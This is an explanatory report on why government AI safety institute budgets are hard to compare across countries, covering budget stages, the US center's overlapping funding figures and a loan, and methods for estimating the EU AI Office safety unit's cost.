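# Why government AI safety institute budgets are hard to compare across countries

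## What are government AI safety institutes, and what can their "budget" mean?

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests or studies advanced AI systems for safety or security. Its staff run evaluations, in which they give a model tasks to find out what it can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Most institutes also write guidance for developers, exchange methods with their counterparts abroad and research better ways to test models.

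*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three have technical staff inside government, a remit confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. They depend on companies agreeing to let them test models. The EU's AI Office is often listed with them, but it regulates the entire AI market under the EU AI Act (Iyer 2024, *From Safety to Innovation*), and one safety unit inside it does most of what an institute does elsewhere.

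The UK and US governments announced the first two institutes in November 2023, at the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Japan's followed in February 2024 and the EU AI Office in May, and that spring Canada and South Korea announced plans for theirs. Singapore's starting date depends on what counts as a start, because its Digital Trust Centre had money and staff before anyone called it a safety institute. The Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* gives June 2022, when the Digital Trust Centre opened. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, has Singapore joining in early 2024.

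The institutes' names have also changed. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and, as SSTI reported, adjusted its priorities. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The center's web page now carries a third name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, so a search of old budget papers for the current name will find nothing. This report uses CAISI for the US center under all three names and calls Canada's institute, which has the same initials, the Canadian institute.

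Every institute has a parent body, the department, agency or university whose accounts contain its money:

- AISI is a directorate of a ministry, the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as the AI Security Institute states on its own website.
- CAISI belongs to a standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is itself part of the Commerce Department.
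- Japan's institute is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for computing.
- South Korea's is in a government-funded research organisation, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.
- Singapore's is in a university, Nanyang Technological University.
- The EU AI Office is inside DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy.

The American arrangement may be changing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, says the center reports directly to NIST's director. Two weeks later, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. If their salaries moved with them, part of the center's cost would leave NIST's accounts even though the work stayed the same.

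### One institute, five budgets

In spring, the technology minister of Norland, an invented country, promises at a summit to spend 100 million crowns over five years on a new institute. This promise is the *announcement*. Newspapers report the 100 million figure the next morning, although no money has moved and nothing binds a later government to the promise.

In summer Norland's parliament passes an act that founds the institute and permits the government to spend up to 25 million crowns on it in the first fiscal year. This is an *authorization*, which sets a spending limit but doesn't provide any money. Legislators put the limit above the yearly average of 20 million to leave room for start-up costs.

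In autumn the same parliament votes on the year's actual funding. Revenue is poor, and the institute gets 16 million. If parliament provides this sum by law for the fiscal year, as Congress does in the US, it is an *appropriation*. If parliament votes a large sum to a ministry, which then plans the institute's share, the 16 million is an *allocation*. An appropriation is easier to check afterwards because the law is public, whereas a ministry can revise an internal plan mid-year and may never publish it.

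The institute can now commit the money. It hires staff, whose salaries total 6 million for the year. At the start of the tenth month it signs a 4 million contract to rent computing for twelve months. It awards 3 million in grants to university teams. By the end of the year it has legally committed 13 million, which is its *obligation*. The other 3 million was meant for hiring researchers, but they took jobs in industry instead. Whether the institute keeps that money or returns it depends on Norland's rules.

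The *outturn*, what the institute actually spent in the year, is smaller still, at 9 million crowns. It includes all 6 million of the salaries, 1 million for the three months of the twelve-month computing contract that fall within the year, and the 2 million that the universities drew of their 3 million. The remaining 4 million of commitments will appear in the next year's outturn, even if parliament votes the institute no money for that year.

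An official could defend any of these numbers (100, 25, 16, 13 or 9 million) as the institute's budget, and the largest is eleven times the smallest. Suppose a neighbouring country made no promise at a summit but gives its institute 12 million crowns a year, and the institute spends all of it. Newspaper figures would put Norland's budget at eight times the neighbour's, even though the neighbour's outturn is a third higher. Dividing Norland's 100 million by five years does not fix the comparison, because 20 million is still more than twice what its institute spent.

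Published accounts rarely show every stage of a budget. The United States reports authorizations, appropriations and obligations, while Britain reports allocations and outturns, so a comparison between the two countries easily pairs stages that do not match. Writers also use the labels loosely. OMFIF's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus* (2024) called the $10 million usually quoted for CAISI a "total funding package". Three months later, the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) described it as the maximum authorized for "FY24/25". By November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) described it as an allocation of $10 million "per year".

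### Staff, machines and grants

Staff can also be counted in different ways. A *post* is a job in the institute's plan, whether or not anyone holds it. *Headcount* is the number of people working there on a given day. A *full-time equivalent* (FTE) measures their time, so two half-time people count as one. If Norland's institute has 50 posts and employs 38 people, 8 of them half-time, its headcount is 38 and its FTE is 34. A government that wants its institute to look large will probably cite the 50 posts.

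An institute's budget can cover both running costs and capital. *Running costs*, such as salaries, rent, travel and rented computing, recur every year. *Capital* pays for things that last, such as servers or a secure building. Suppose that Norland's institute, instead of renting computing at 4 million crowns a year, bought machines for 12 million that wore out after three years. Its budget would rise sharply in the year of purchase and fall afterwards, although it would have the same computing throughout. Two institutes with equal capacity can therefore have very different budgets in any single year because one rents and the other buys.

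*Grants* are payments to outside researchers. They may advance the science a good deal, but they don't add testers to the institute's own staff. For example, BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart* reported that the Canadian institute had pledged that sum to the Alignment Project, a research programme that AISI runs. In the invented case, subtracting grants from the outturn leaves 7 million crowns for the institute's own people and machines.

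### Why anyone compares institutes

To check whether a government kept a funding promise, people need that country's announcement and its outturns for the same years, but no exchange rates or country rankings. For Norland, the test is whether five years of outturns add up to 100 million. A first year of 9 million is below the average of 20 million, but this is weak evidence of a broken promise because a new institute cannot hire everyone at once. The test also requires the promise to cover a stated period. In October 2026 the British government said that it would invest an additional £120 million in AISI, but AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* does not give the number of years. Until the government gives dates, nobody can say when the promise falls due.

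Far more often, the comparison is used to argue for more money. The Center for AI Policy published its figures in September 2024, after Congresswoman Haley Stevens had raised the US institute's funding in a House committee, and argued that the US had announced less than the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore. *AI oversight*, an opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint, compared £240 million and a yearly budget of about £66 million for the British institute with $10 million a year for the American one. The Associated Press put the American sum at about one-eighth of the British annual budget, and repeated the ratio at the end of November in a story carried as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Industry also argues for more funding. OpenAI has asked US policymakers for more money for CAISI, according to the Associated Press, and *Budget Bytes* (2026),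 from the British technology trade association techUK, counts the £120 million as a win because techUK had asked for more AISI funding in its submission.

For this purpose, the comparison should use each country's appropriation or allocation for the coming year, because legislators or ministers can still change it. In the Mint column, only the £66 million and the $10 million might be comparable, since the £240 million covers more than one year. The Center for AI Policy argued that comparing raw sums made the US look better than it should, because the US invests far more in AI than any other country with an institute, so an equal budget would still be a smaller share of that investment. This argument is reasonable if an institute's workload grows with its home industry, but weaker if the institute mainly tests a handful of leading models, which costs about the same wherever the developers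 are based.

Others want to judge whether an institute can test the models it is supposed to test. This has become a practical question for governments that might rely on another country's institute. In December 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered AISI's expertise to other countries in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A foreign minister weighing a similar offer from Norland would need to know about the institute's 34 FTE, preferably only the technical ones, and the 7 million crowns it spent on its own work. The 100 million, and even the 16 million, would be of little use.

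Budgets are an incomplete guide to what an institute can do. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, notes that the institutes compete for engineers with well-funded companies, and that the quality of their testing depends partly on how much access companies give them to their models. At the end of September 2026, CAISI's careers page listed six teams, from cyber to chemical and biological risks, and none of them was hiring. The Associated Press found in November that the center had no permanent leader. An annual budget of $10 million would not show whether the center had a full staff or a permanent director.

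CSIS made this broader kind of judgement in 2024, when it treated similar budgets and staff sizes as a strong foundation for cooperation between the institutes. It wrote that annual budgets hovered around $10 million, with some exceptions. These were a British yearly budget of about £50 million, which came from CSIS's own sources, an American request for an increase that Congress had yet to approve, and a Canadian pledge with no stated period. Each belongs to a different stage of the chain, and only the British one was a yearly budget.

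### Headline figures in December 2026

The British multi-year total comes from Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and the October addition also appears in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The American figure comes from the Associated Press, the Canadian one from CSIS and the European one from the Centre for Future Generations. Singapore's figure is what its government put into the Digital Trust Centre when it opened in 2022.

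| Institute | Headline figure | Kind of figure | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | £240m | Spending Review settlement, 2025 | Several years |
| UK (AISI) | about £66m | Yearly budget, press figure, September 2026 | One year |
| UK (AISI) | £120m | Addition in the October 2026 Budget | None in AFP's report |
| US (CAISI) | $10m | Yearly allocation, press figure, November 2026 | One year |
| Canada | C$50m | Announcement, April 2024 | None in the announcement, according to CSIS |
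| EU (AI Office) | €46.5m | Set-up funding | Start-up phase |
| Singapore (Digital Trust Centre) | S$50m | Founding investment, June 2022 | Several years |

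## Why does the US center have several different budgets for the same year?

Most people who quote a budget for CAISI use $10 million a year. For fiscal 2026, which ran from 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026, there are at least three other figures: $11 million from NIST itself, about $15 million by a journalist's count, and $56 million for all of NIST's AI work. The figures differ because Congress gives money to NIST rather than to the center, and because the center has also had a loan from another part of the government.

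### "Up to" $10 million

Congress funded fiscal 2026 through a large spending act passed in January 2026, more than three months into the year. The act sets a total for NIST's research account, and the House and Senate appropriations committees explain how to divide it in a companion document, the joint explanatory statement. *FY26 Appropriations*, from the budget-forecasting service Federal Budget IQ, quotes their two instructions on AI. The committees wanted NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million of that on expanding the work through CAISI.

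"No less than" sets a minimum for NIST's AI spending, while "up to" sets only a maximum for CAISI. NIST would break the committees' instruction if it spent $54 million on AI, but it could spend $4 million on CAISI, or nothing, and stay within the limit. The wording therefore guarantees money for AI at NIST but not for CAISI.

Agencies take these instructions seriously. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives the explanatory statement the same effect on the division of funds as a statement from a House-Senate conference committee. According to Federal Budget IQ, agencies must also get the committees' approval before they cut or move money for any activity the statement lists. That requirement would make it awkward for NIST to give the center very little money, but the listed amount is only a maximum, so it is doubtful that a smaller sum would count as a cut.

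NIST's spend plan would be a better guide to what CAISI gets. The committees required it within 45 days of the act becoming law, or by March. In June, Thomas Gates, who directs NIST's budget office, and his colleague Christopher Szakal presented a timeline of the budget process. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) still listed the 2026 spend plan as "under Executive Branch review", more than eight months into the fiscal year.

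People often drop the words "up to" when they repeat the $10 million figure. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) kept them. In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined 25 other organisations in a letter to leaders of the House appropriations committee that described the sum as "$10 million allocated" to the center. By July, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* described it as money that CAISI "received". Both later descriptions may turn out to be true, but the explanatory statement is not evidence for them.

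### NIST's $11 million

NIST gave its own figure in the spring of 2026, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which lists an "existing base of $11 million" for CAISI. In American budget papers, the *base* is roughly what a programme would cost if it carried on unchanged, and agencies measure requested increases from it.

Inflation does not explain why the base is $1 million above the ceiling. NIST raised its whole AI line by only 1.7 percent for inflation, which would add about $170,000 to $10 million. Gates and Szakal, who measured from the 2026 level before any adjustment for inflation, also used $11.0 million as the center's starting point.

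NIST has not explained the extra $1 million. It may have come from NIST's AI line for 2026, which is $56 million, exactly $1 million above the floor that the committees set. Alternatively, the $11 million may include older work or overheads. The committees' $10 million was for expanding NIST's work through the center, which arguably leaves NIST free to support the center's existing work from other funds.

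The $11 million figure is the better of the two for comparing countries because it comes from NIST, the center's parent body, which estimated what the center costs in a year. It is still a planning figure, so NIST could have spent more or less.

The $56 million is the "Artificial Intelligence" line in NIST's accounts. It funds CAISI as well as guidelines, benchmarks and standards that other parts of the agency produce. CAISI's $11 million is about a fifth of the line, so using the whole line as the center's budget would overstate that budget about fivefold.

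### The $10 million loan

The $15 million figure comes from *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, an outlet that covers AI policy. The article adds the $10 million from Congress to half of a $10 million loan, which it describes as split across two years. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for technology projects across the federal government.

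People have described this money in three ways. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and property for the rest of the government, called it an "investment" when it announced the money in July 2024, and did not mention repayment (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*, 2024). Congresswoman Haley Stevens called it a "one-time grant" in FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Two years later, Transformer called it a loan.

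The fund's records support Transformer's account. The Technology Modernization Fund's project page, *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*, lists a total of $10 million, a start date of July 2024 and a "repayment status" of 20 percent. The page doesn't define this percentage, which could mean that NIST owes a fifth of the money or has already repaid a fifth.

Another project suggests that the percentage is the share an agency has repaid so far. In December 2025 a GSA spokesperson told FedScoop that a new award to the Energy Department was a "100% repayment investment". *Our investments*, the Technology Modernization Fund's list of all its projects, lists an Energy Department award from the same month with a repayment status of "not yet initiated". If this is the same award, the status must refer to repayments made, because the department had not begun repaying the full amount it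 owed. On that reading, if NIST owes the full $10 million, it has repaid $2 million. The fund may have agreed to accept less than full repayment, in which case the 20 percent would be a share of a smaller sum.

#### When the money arrived

NIST's accounts show when it received the loan. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a $5.7 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2024. The following year's submission lists another transfer, of $4.3 million, in fiscal 2025, which brings the total to $10.0 million.

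NIST did not name the project in either document, so the link to the loan is an inference. It is a strong one because the transfers came from the agency that announced the loan, began in the same fiscal year as the loan, and add up to its full amount. The $4.3 million is almost certainly the second instalment, so adding it to the $10 million loan would count it twice.

The dates also cause a problem for the $15 million. The loan arrived over two years, fiscal 2024 and 2025, and NIST recorded no transfer from GSA for fiscal 2026. If the loan is counted in the years it arrived, none of it belongs in the 2026 budget.

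Transformer's total is easier to defend as an estimate of the money available to the center. A copy of the fund's project list from December 2025 or later shows that NIST had committed $5.8 million of the loan, which left $4.2 million. Adding this to the $10 million or $11 million for the year gives about $14 million to $15 million. But NIST was using the remainder slowly. The project page, which appears to be more recent, lists $6.2 million in commitments, only about $0.4 million more. About $15 million is therefore a fair guess at what CAISI had available in fiscal 2026, but it is probably more than CAISI used.

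#### Whether a loan is budget

A loan lets an institute spend more now but leaves its parent body with less to spend later. If NIST repays the whole $10 million, the loan will have added nothing to its resources over ten years and only brought some spending forward, whereas an appropriation of the same size would have added $10 million.

When comparing what institutes can do in a given year, it makes sense to count the part of the loan that the center uses that year and to show it separately from the appropriation. Only the part of the loan that nobody has to repay should count in a comparison of how much governments have chosen to spend on their institutes.

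Repayments should also be counted against the budget they come from, but neither NIST nor the fund has stated which part of NIST's budget that is. If they come out of CAISI's share, a $2 million repayment in a year with an $11 million budget leaves the center $9 million. If NIST pays from elsewhere in its budget, the loan works like a grant for the center, and other NIST programmes pay for it.

### Did CAISI receive $10 million three years running?

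FedScoop's July 2026 article described the $10 million for fiscal 2026 as equal to what the center received in each of the previous two years. Congress set roughly the same limit for those years, but the laws don't show how much the center received.

In fiscal 2024, Congress gave NIST "up to $10 million" to set up the institute, according to FedScoop. As in 2026, this was a maximum. Congress also cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12 percent that year, so the new institute had to compete with established laboratories for less money.

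For fiscal 2025, Congress passed a full-year *continuing resolution* instead of an ordinary spending act. This kind of law keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level when legislators haven't agreed on a new budget. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2026 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*, it funded most accounts in NIST's part of the budget at their 2024 level. In their March 2026 update, Gates and Szakal put NIST's laboratory funding at $857.2 million in both years. It is reasonable to suppose that CAISI also had about $10 million again in fiscal 2025, but the steady total does not prove it, because continuing resolutions usually set totals for whole accounts and let the agency divide the money within them.

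FedScoop's comparison also leaves out the loan, which changes the trend:

| Fiscal year | From Congress | Loan money transferred from GSA | New money in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10m | $5.7m | Up to $15.7m |
| 2025 | About $10m, if NIST kept to the 2024 level | $4.3m | About $14.3m |
| 2026 | Up to $10m (NIST's base: $11m) | None | $10m to $11m |

By this count, the center's new funding fell by about a third in two years, while the figure that journalists quote stayed the same. Its spending may not have fallen, because the 2024 instalment came near the end of that fiscal year and NIST listed all $5.7 million of it as uncommitted when the year closed.

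### Money provided and money committed

Appropriations and obligations can differ greatly, as they do for NIST's AI budget line. The figures below cover the whole line, and CAISI is only part of it.

| NIST's AI line | Appropriated | Obligated |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2025 | $51.0m | $38.2m |
| Fiscal 2026 | $56.0m | $70.0m (expected) |

Measured by obligations, NIST's AI budget was about to rise by 83 percent in a single year, but the amount Congress provided rose by 10 percent.

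Most of the difference is 2025 money that NIST committed late or had not yet committed. NIST can carry unused money in its research account into the next year, and it ended fiscal 2025 with $81.0 million uncommitted across the account. In the AI line, it committed $12.8 million less than Congress had provided for 2025, then planned to commit $14.0 million more than Congress provided for 2026. The $1.2 million difference between those two amounts might be older balances or part of the loan, but NIST gave no breakdown.

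The $70.0 million reflects NIST's assumption that it would commit all the money it had, rather than a forecast in the usual sense. For the research account as a whole, NIST's expected obligations in 2026 equal all the new money plus the entire balance from 2025, to the thousand dollars. NIST did not commit everything it had in 2025, so the final figure for the AI line will probably be lower, with some of the money carried into fiscal 2027.

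NIST also committed only 75 percent of its AI appropriation in fiscal 2025, compared with 97 percent for quantum science and 98 percent for biotechnology. Unfilled posts probably do not explain the difference, because all three budget lines had about the same number of working staff per post. More likely, spending on contracts, grants or equipment was delayed.

The loan may inflate the AI figure. Transfers from GSA add to what NIST can commit, but they are not part of its appropriation. If NIST recorded its spending from the loan under AI, the $38.2 million includes that spending, and NIST committed even less of the $51.0 million that Congress appropriated.

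None of this shows how much of its own budget CAISI used. The center may have committed every dollar while other AI programmes fell behind, or it may have been the main cause of the gap. Only the obligations from the loan, $6.2 million out of $10 million, are clearly for the center's own work. This is a serious obstacle to comparing CAISI with AISI, because the closest American equivalent to a British outturn is an obligation, and NIST reports obligations of appropriated money only for a budget line five times the center's size.

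### Requests that Congress did not fund

Some of the largest budget figures reported for the US center are proposals. Every year the president sends Congress a budget request and members of Congress propose their own amounts, but neither gives an agency any money.

In the earliest of these proposals, Stevens and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte asked for an additional $10 million for the institute in the fiscal 2024 round, which would have doubled its limit. Stevens told FedScoop that Congress had not granted the request.

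The Biden administration then asked for much more. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* sought an additional $47.7 million and 44 new posts for AI research, testing and standards. This money was for NIST's AI work in general, so not all of it was meant for the institute. The continuing resolution instead kept NIST's laboratory funding at its previous level, so any extra money for AI would have had to come from other laboratories.

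For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration requested no increases at NIST and proposed a 17 percent cut to its laboratory programmes. Congress largely refused the cut, providing $843.9 million for the laboratories, $13.3 million less than the year before. It also added the instruction about CAISI, so the center's $10 million limit for 2026 came from Congress rather than the president's request.

### Bills that would raise the limit

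A bill by Obernolte, H.R. 9363, would establish CAISI in law and authorize $20 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, Roll Call reported. The bill would only authorize the money, so the appropriations committees could still give the center $10 million, or nothing. FedScoop nevertheless wrote in July that the bill "provides" $20 million a year.

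The $20 million figure had more to do with procedure than with what CAISI needs. According to Transformer, a House rule keeps new bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, which was $20 million for this bill. Obernolte himself called the amount insufficient and proposed $100 million a year.

Accounts differ on what happened to that proposal. Roll Call and FedScoop reported that Obernolte offered it as an amendment and then withdrew it. Transformer's sources said that amendments to raise the funding were never formally introduced. Either way, the bill did not include the $100 million. Obernolte conceded that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on the number before the bill went further.

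The same $100 million appears in the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They had not introduced it when Transformer wrote about it in July. Later that month, Obernolte repeated his estimate at a hearing. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, agreed there that CAISI could use more resources but did not endorse a sum. By then, H.R. 9363 had passed the science committee but still needed to pass the full House and the Senate.

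### The request for fiscal 2027

The administration had already requested an additional $16 million for CAISI in NIST's fiscal 2027 budget submission. This was the only programme increase in a budget that would cut quantum science by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent. About $11 million of the increase was for rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million was for research and published evaluations of the most advanced models. NIST expected the center to publish eight evaluation reports in 2027 with the increase and four without it.

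NIST added the $16 million to the base of $11 million and arrived at $27 million. In June, Gates and Szakal gave the total as $28 million. The administration had not raised its request in between. In both documents, NIST wanted $73.0 million for its whole AI line, and the two totals for CAISI differ only in how they treat inflation:

- **The budget submission** starts from $56.9 million, which is the 2026 level of $56.0 million plus $0.9 million for inflation. The increase is then $16.1 million.
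- **The June slides** start from the $56.0 million itself. The increase is then $17.0 million, and Gates and Szakal assigned all of it to CAISI.

The $28 million therefore includes money to cover inflation for AI work throughout NIST, most of which is not CAISI's. The $27 million is the better figure for what the administration requested, and it is more than the $20 million that H.R. 9363 would permit for the same year.

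By 16 June the House had produced its version of the fiscal 2027 budget, with $725.4 million for NIST's laboratories, $3.8 million less than the administration wanted. Gates and Szakal did not give a House figure for CAISI. The House total would leave room for the center's increase if legislators accepted the cuts to quantum science and biotechnology, but those cuts might be unpopular. The Senate had not yet produced its version, and the two chambers would have to agree on one.

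Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October 2026. In November, the Associated Press still put CAISI's funding at $10 million a year, which suggests that the increase had not reached the center, although the AP may have repeated the 2026 figure. The $27 million remains a request unless Congress adopts it in a final spending act or the accompanying statement. If Congress uses another full-year continuing resolution, as it did for fiscal 2025, the center's funding will probably stay near its 2026 level.

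## How is an institute costed when it has no budget line of its own?

CAISI's share of NIST's AI line is on record, but other institutes are harder to cost because their money is not listed separately in the accounts of a much larger parent body. People who compare these institutes tend to make the mistake of either counting the parent body's whole programme as the institute's budget or entering "unclear" or a blank, which readers of a ranking can easily take for zero.

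Counting a whole programme's budget as the institute's can greatly overstate what the institute receives. In March 2025 the European Commission adopted a plan to spend €1.3 billion between 2025 and 2027 through the Digital Europe Programme, which also pays for the EU AI Office's operations. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued Digital Europe Programme including EUR 1.3 billion investment* presents the whole sum in its title as an investment in AI, although the plan also covers cloud computing, shared data and cybersecurity. That sum is about 28 times the €46.5 million usually quoted for the AI Office.

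Even €46.5 million is too high for a comparison with AISI or CAISI, because most of the AI Office's staff do other work.

### What the €46.5 million covered

Trackers and journalists take the figure from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG). CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* describes it as an initial budget that the Commission reallocated from existing budgets, but does not give a breakdown or the period it covers.

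The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) doesn't name a sum, but Article 8 sets out who pays for what:

- **Permanent officials** come from the staff of DG Connect, the office's parent department.
- **Other staff**, roughly those on contracts, are paid with money moved from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme.
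- **Operations** are paid for from the part of the same programme set aside for AI.

If the €46.5 million is the money the Commission moved out of Digital Europe, it probably leaves out the officials' salaries, which would mean the office cost more than that figure.

The decision does not create a budget line for the AI Office, although the law firm Baker McKenzie wrote that the office would have "a separate budget line". A footnote states that the office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's Financial Regulation. European Offices have their own line in the Commission's budget, so the AI Office, despite its name, does not automatically get one.

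The period that the €46.5 million covers is also uncertain. In early 2024 the Commission told member states that it did not count on extra financing within the EU's 2021–2027 budget (Kroet 2024, *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals*). The office started work in February 2024 and that budget ends in 2027, so four years is a natural upper limit, although one tracker assumed five. Over four years, €46.5 million comes to €11.6 million a year.

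Salaries offer a rough check on whether the €46.5 million was for a single year. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from 2025, found job advertisements offering $55,000 to $120,000. At those salaries, the roughly 100 staff the Commission had planned for would cost $5.5 million to $12 million a year. Transformer converted the €46.5 million to $55 million, which would pay them all for four and a half to ten years. Either the money was meant to last several years or much of it was for other things, such as computing and outside studies. A single-year budget is therefore less likely, but still possible.

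### An office with several jobs

The AI Office has six units, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. One is the AI Safety unit, another handles regulation and compliance, and the others mostly support the development and use of AI. EUbusiness describes a robotics unit that funds research, a "societal good" unit that works on weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, and an innovation unit that oversees a network of AI Factories, which give companies access to European supercomputers.

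The Commission combined these jobs on purpose. Roberto Viola, the head of DG Connect, said that the office had "to always look at the two sides of the coin" (Greenacre, 2024, *European Commission launches artificial intelligence office to enforce new rules*). Because the jobs are combined, the office's total cost does not show how much the EU spends on testing models for safety.

The office has technical staff inside government but lacks the other two characteristics that IAPS found in the first institutes. CFG argued that it is not a safety institute, because the Commission designed it around the AI Act and only later gave it the role of one. The safety unit resembles the first institutes much more closely.

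In 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that over 40 of the office's more than 140 staff worked in the safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The office's web page lists more than 125 staff, but Transformer published the same number in 2025, so the page is probably out of date.

Comparisons with Britain usually don't separate the safety unit from the rest of the EU AI Office. Transformer compared the whole office's €46.5 million with an initial £100 million for AISI and concluded that AISI had more than double the funding. If the safety unit's share of the money matched its share of the staff, AISI's funding would be more than eight times the unit's. Neither ratio accounts for the number of years each sum was meant to cover.

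### Estimating the cost from the share of staff

The simplest way to estimate a hidden budget is to assume that every employee of the parent body costs the same:

*institute's cost = parent's cost × (institute's staff ÷ parent's staff)*

For the EU's safety unit, 40 of 140 staff is 29 percent, and 29 percent of €46.5 million is about €13.3 million.

The estimate depends heavily on which staff figures go into the formula. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024), a member of the European Parliament who was arguing for a much larger staff, counted about 85 people in the office, around 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. Those 30 are a different group from the safety unit, since implementing the Act includes legal and compliance work. A third option is to use the plans from 2024, when the Commission expected about 100 staff and officials told CSIS that the safety unit would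 have about 50.

| Staff figures | Unit's share | Cost if €46.5m covered one year | Cost per year if it covered four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 140 (Virkkunen's reply, 2026) | 29% | €13.3m | €3.3m |
| 40 of 125 (the office's web page) | 32% | €14.9m | €3.7m |
| 30 of 85 (Voss, December 2024) | 35% | €16.4m | €4.1m |
| 50 of 100 (plans in 2024) | 50% | €23.3m | €5.8m |

The highest estimate is seven times the lowest. The choice of period changes the result by a factor of four, and the choice of staff figures by a factor of less than two. A researcher who can settle only one of these questions would therefore narrow the range more by finding the period.

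The top row is the best of the four because it uses actual staff in the right unit. It still combines 2026 staff numbers with money the Commission set aside when the office opened, and the office's budget may have changed since.

Salaries again provide a check. At the advertised rates, 40 people would earn between €1.9 million and €4.1 million a year in total, before pensions, computing and outside contracts, so the unit could hardly cost less than that. If it cost €13.3 million, at least two-thirds of the money would go on things other than salaries. That is possible for a unit that tests AI models, but it needs evidence. On current information, about €3 million to €13 million a year is a reasonable range, and a single figure would be misleading.

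The method can also show a change where there was none. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the AI Act, estimated that new supervisory tasks for the AI Office would need 53 FTE, 15 of which could come from existing Commission staff. Suppose all 53 joined the office but none joined the safety unit. The unit's share would fall from 29 percent to 21 percent, and its estimated cost from €13.3 million to €9.6 million, although its staff and work had not changed. To avoid this, the parent's cost and both staff counts should come from the same year.

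### Estimating the cost by function

The other method starts from the work. It involves listing what the parent body does, deciding which tasks an institute would do, and adding up the cost of those tasks wherever they take place. The AI Office's founding decision gives a long list of tasks, some of which are easy to sort:

| Task of the AI Office | Would an institute do it? |
|---|---|
| Develop methods and benchmarks for evaluating general-purpose models | Yes |
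| Watch for unforeseen risks from those models | Yes |
| Draw up codes of practice with developers | Partly, since institutes also write guidance |
| Evaluate a model while investigating a possible breach of the law | Depends on whether testing for enforcement counts |
| Run the secretariat of the AI Board, where member states meet | No |
| Support start-ups and the use of AI | No |

The fourth task causes the most trouble. An engineer who tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack does much the same work for a regulator as for an institute, though the regulator may need more documentation and lawyers to defend the result. If the safety unit spent half its time on enforcement and the estimate excluded that time, the unit would count as 20 people instead of 40, and the estimate would fall from €13.3 million to €6.6 million.

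Counting by function can also give a higher estimate than counting the safety unit's staff, because some of the relevant work happens outside the unit. Under the founding decision, the office is to work with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency to evaluate and test models. The EU's cybersecurity agency also supports DG Connect, according to Pisonero Hernández.

Some testing may never appear in public accounts. Under the 2025 proposal, the Commission would check certain high-risk AI systems before companies could sell them, and charge the companies for the checks. If it handed a test to an outside body, the company would pay that body directly. The EU would then have more testing without any increase in the AI Office's spending.

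The function method is in principle better for comparing countries because it measures the same activity everywhere, but it requires records of how people spend their time, which governments seldom publish. The staff method is cruder, but other people can check it. A sensible compromise is to estimate the cost with the staff method, then use the list of functions to judge whether the estimate is too high or too low.

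### Costs that the parent body pays

An institute needs offices, security checks, lawyers, and people to run payroll and recruitment. These are *overheads*, costs that support the whole organisation rather than one project. An independent institute pays them from its own budget, but if an institute is part of a larger body, that body may pay them, and they then do not appear in the institute's figures.

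The UK's science department, AISI's parent, may provide the institute's building and legal advice without charging them to AISI's allocation. The £66 million a year that the press quotes for AISI may or may not include these costs, so it might understate what the institute costs the government. The $11 million base for CAISI has the same ambiguity.

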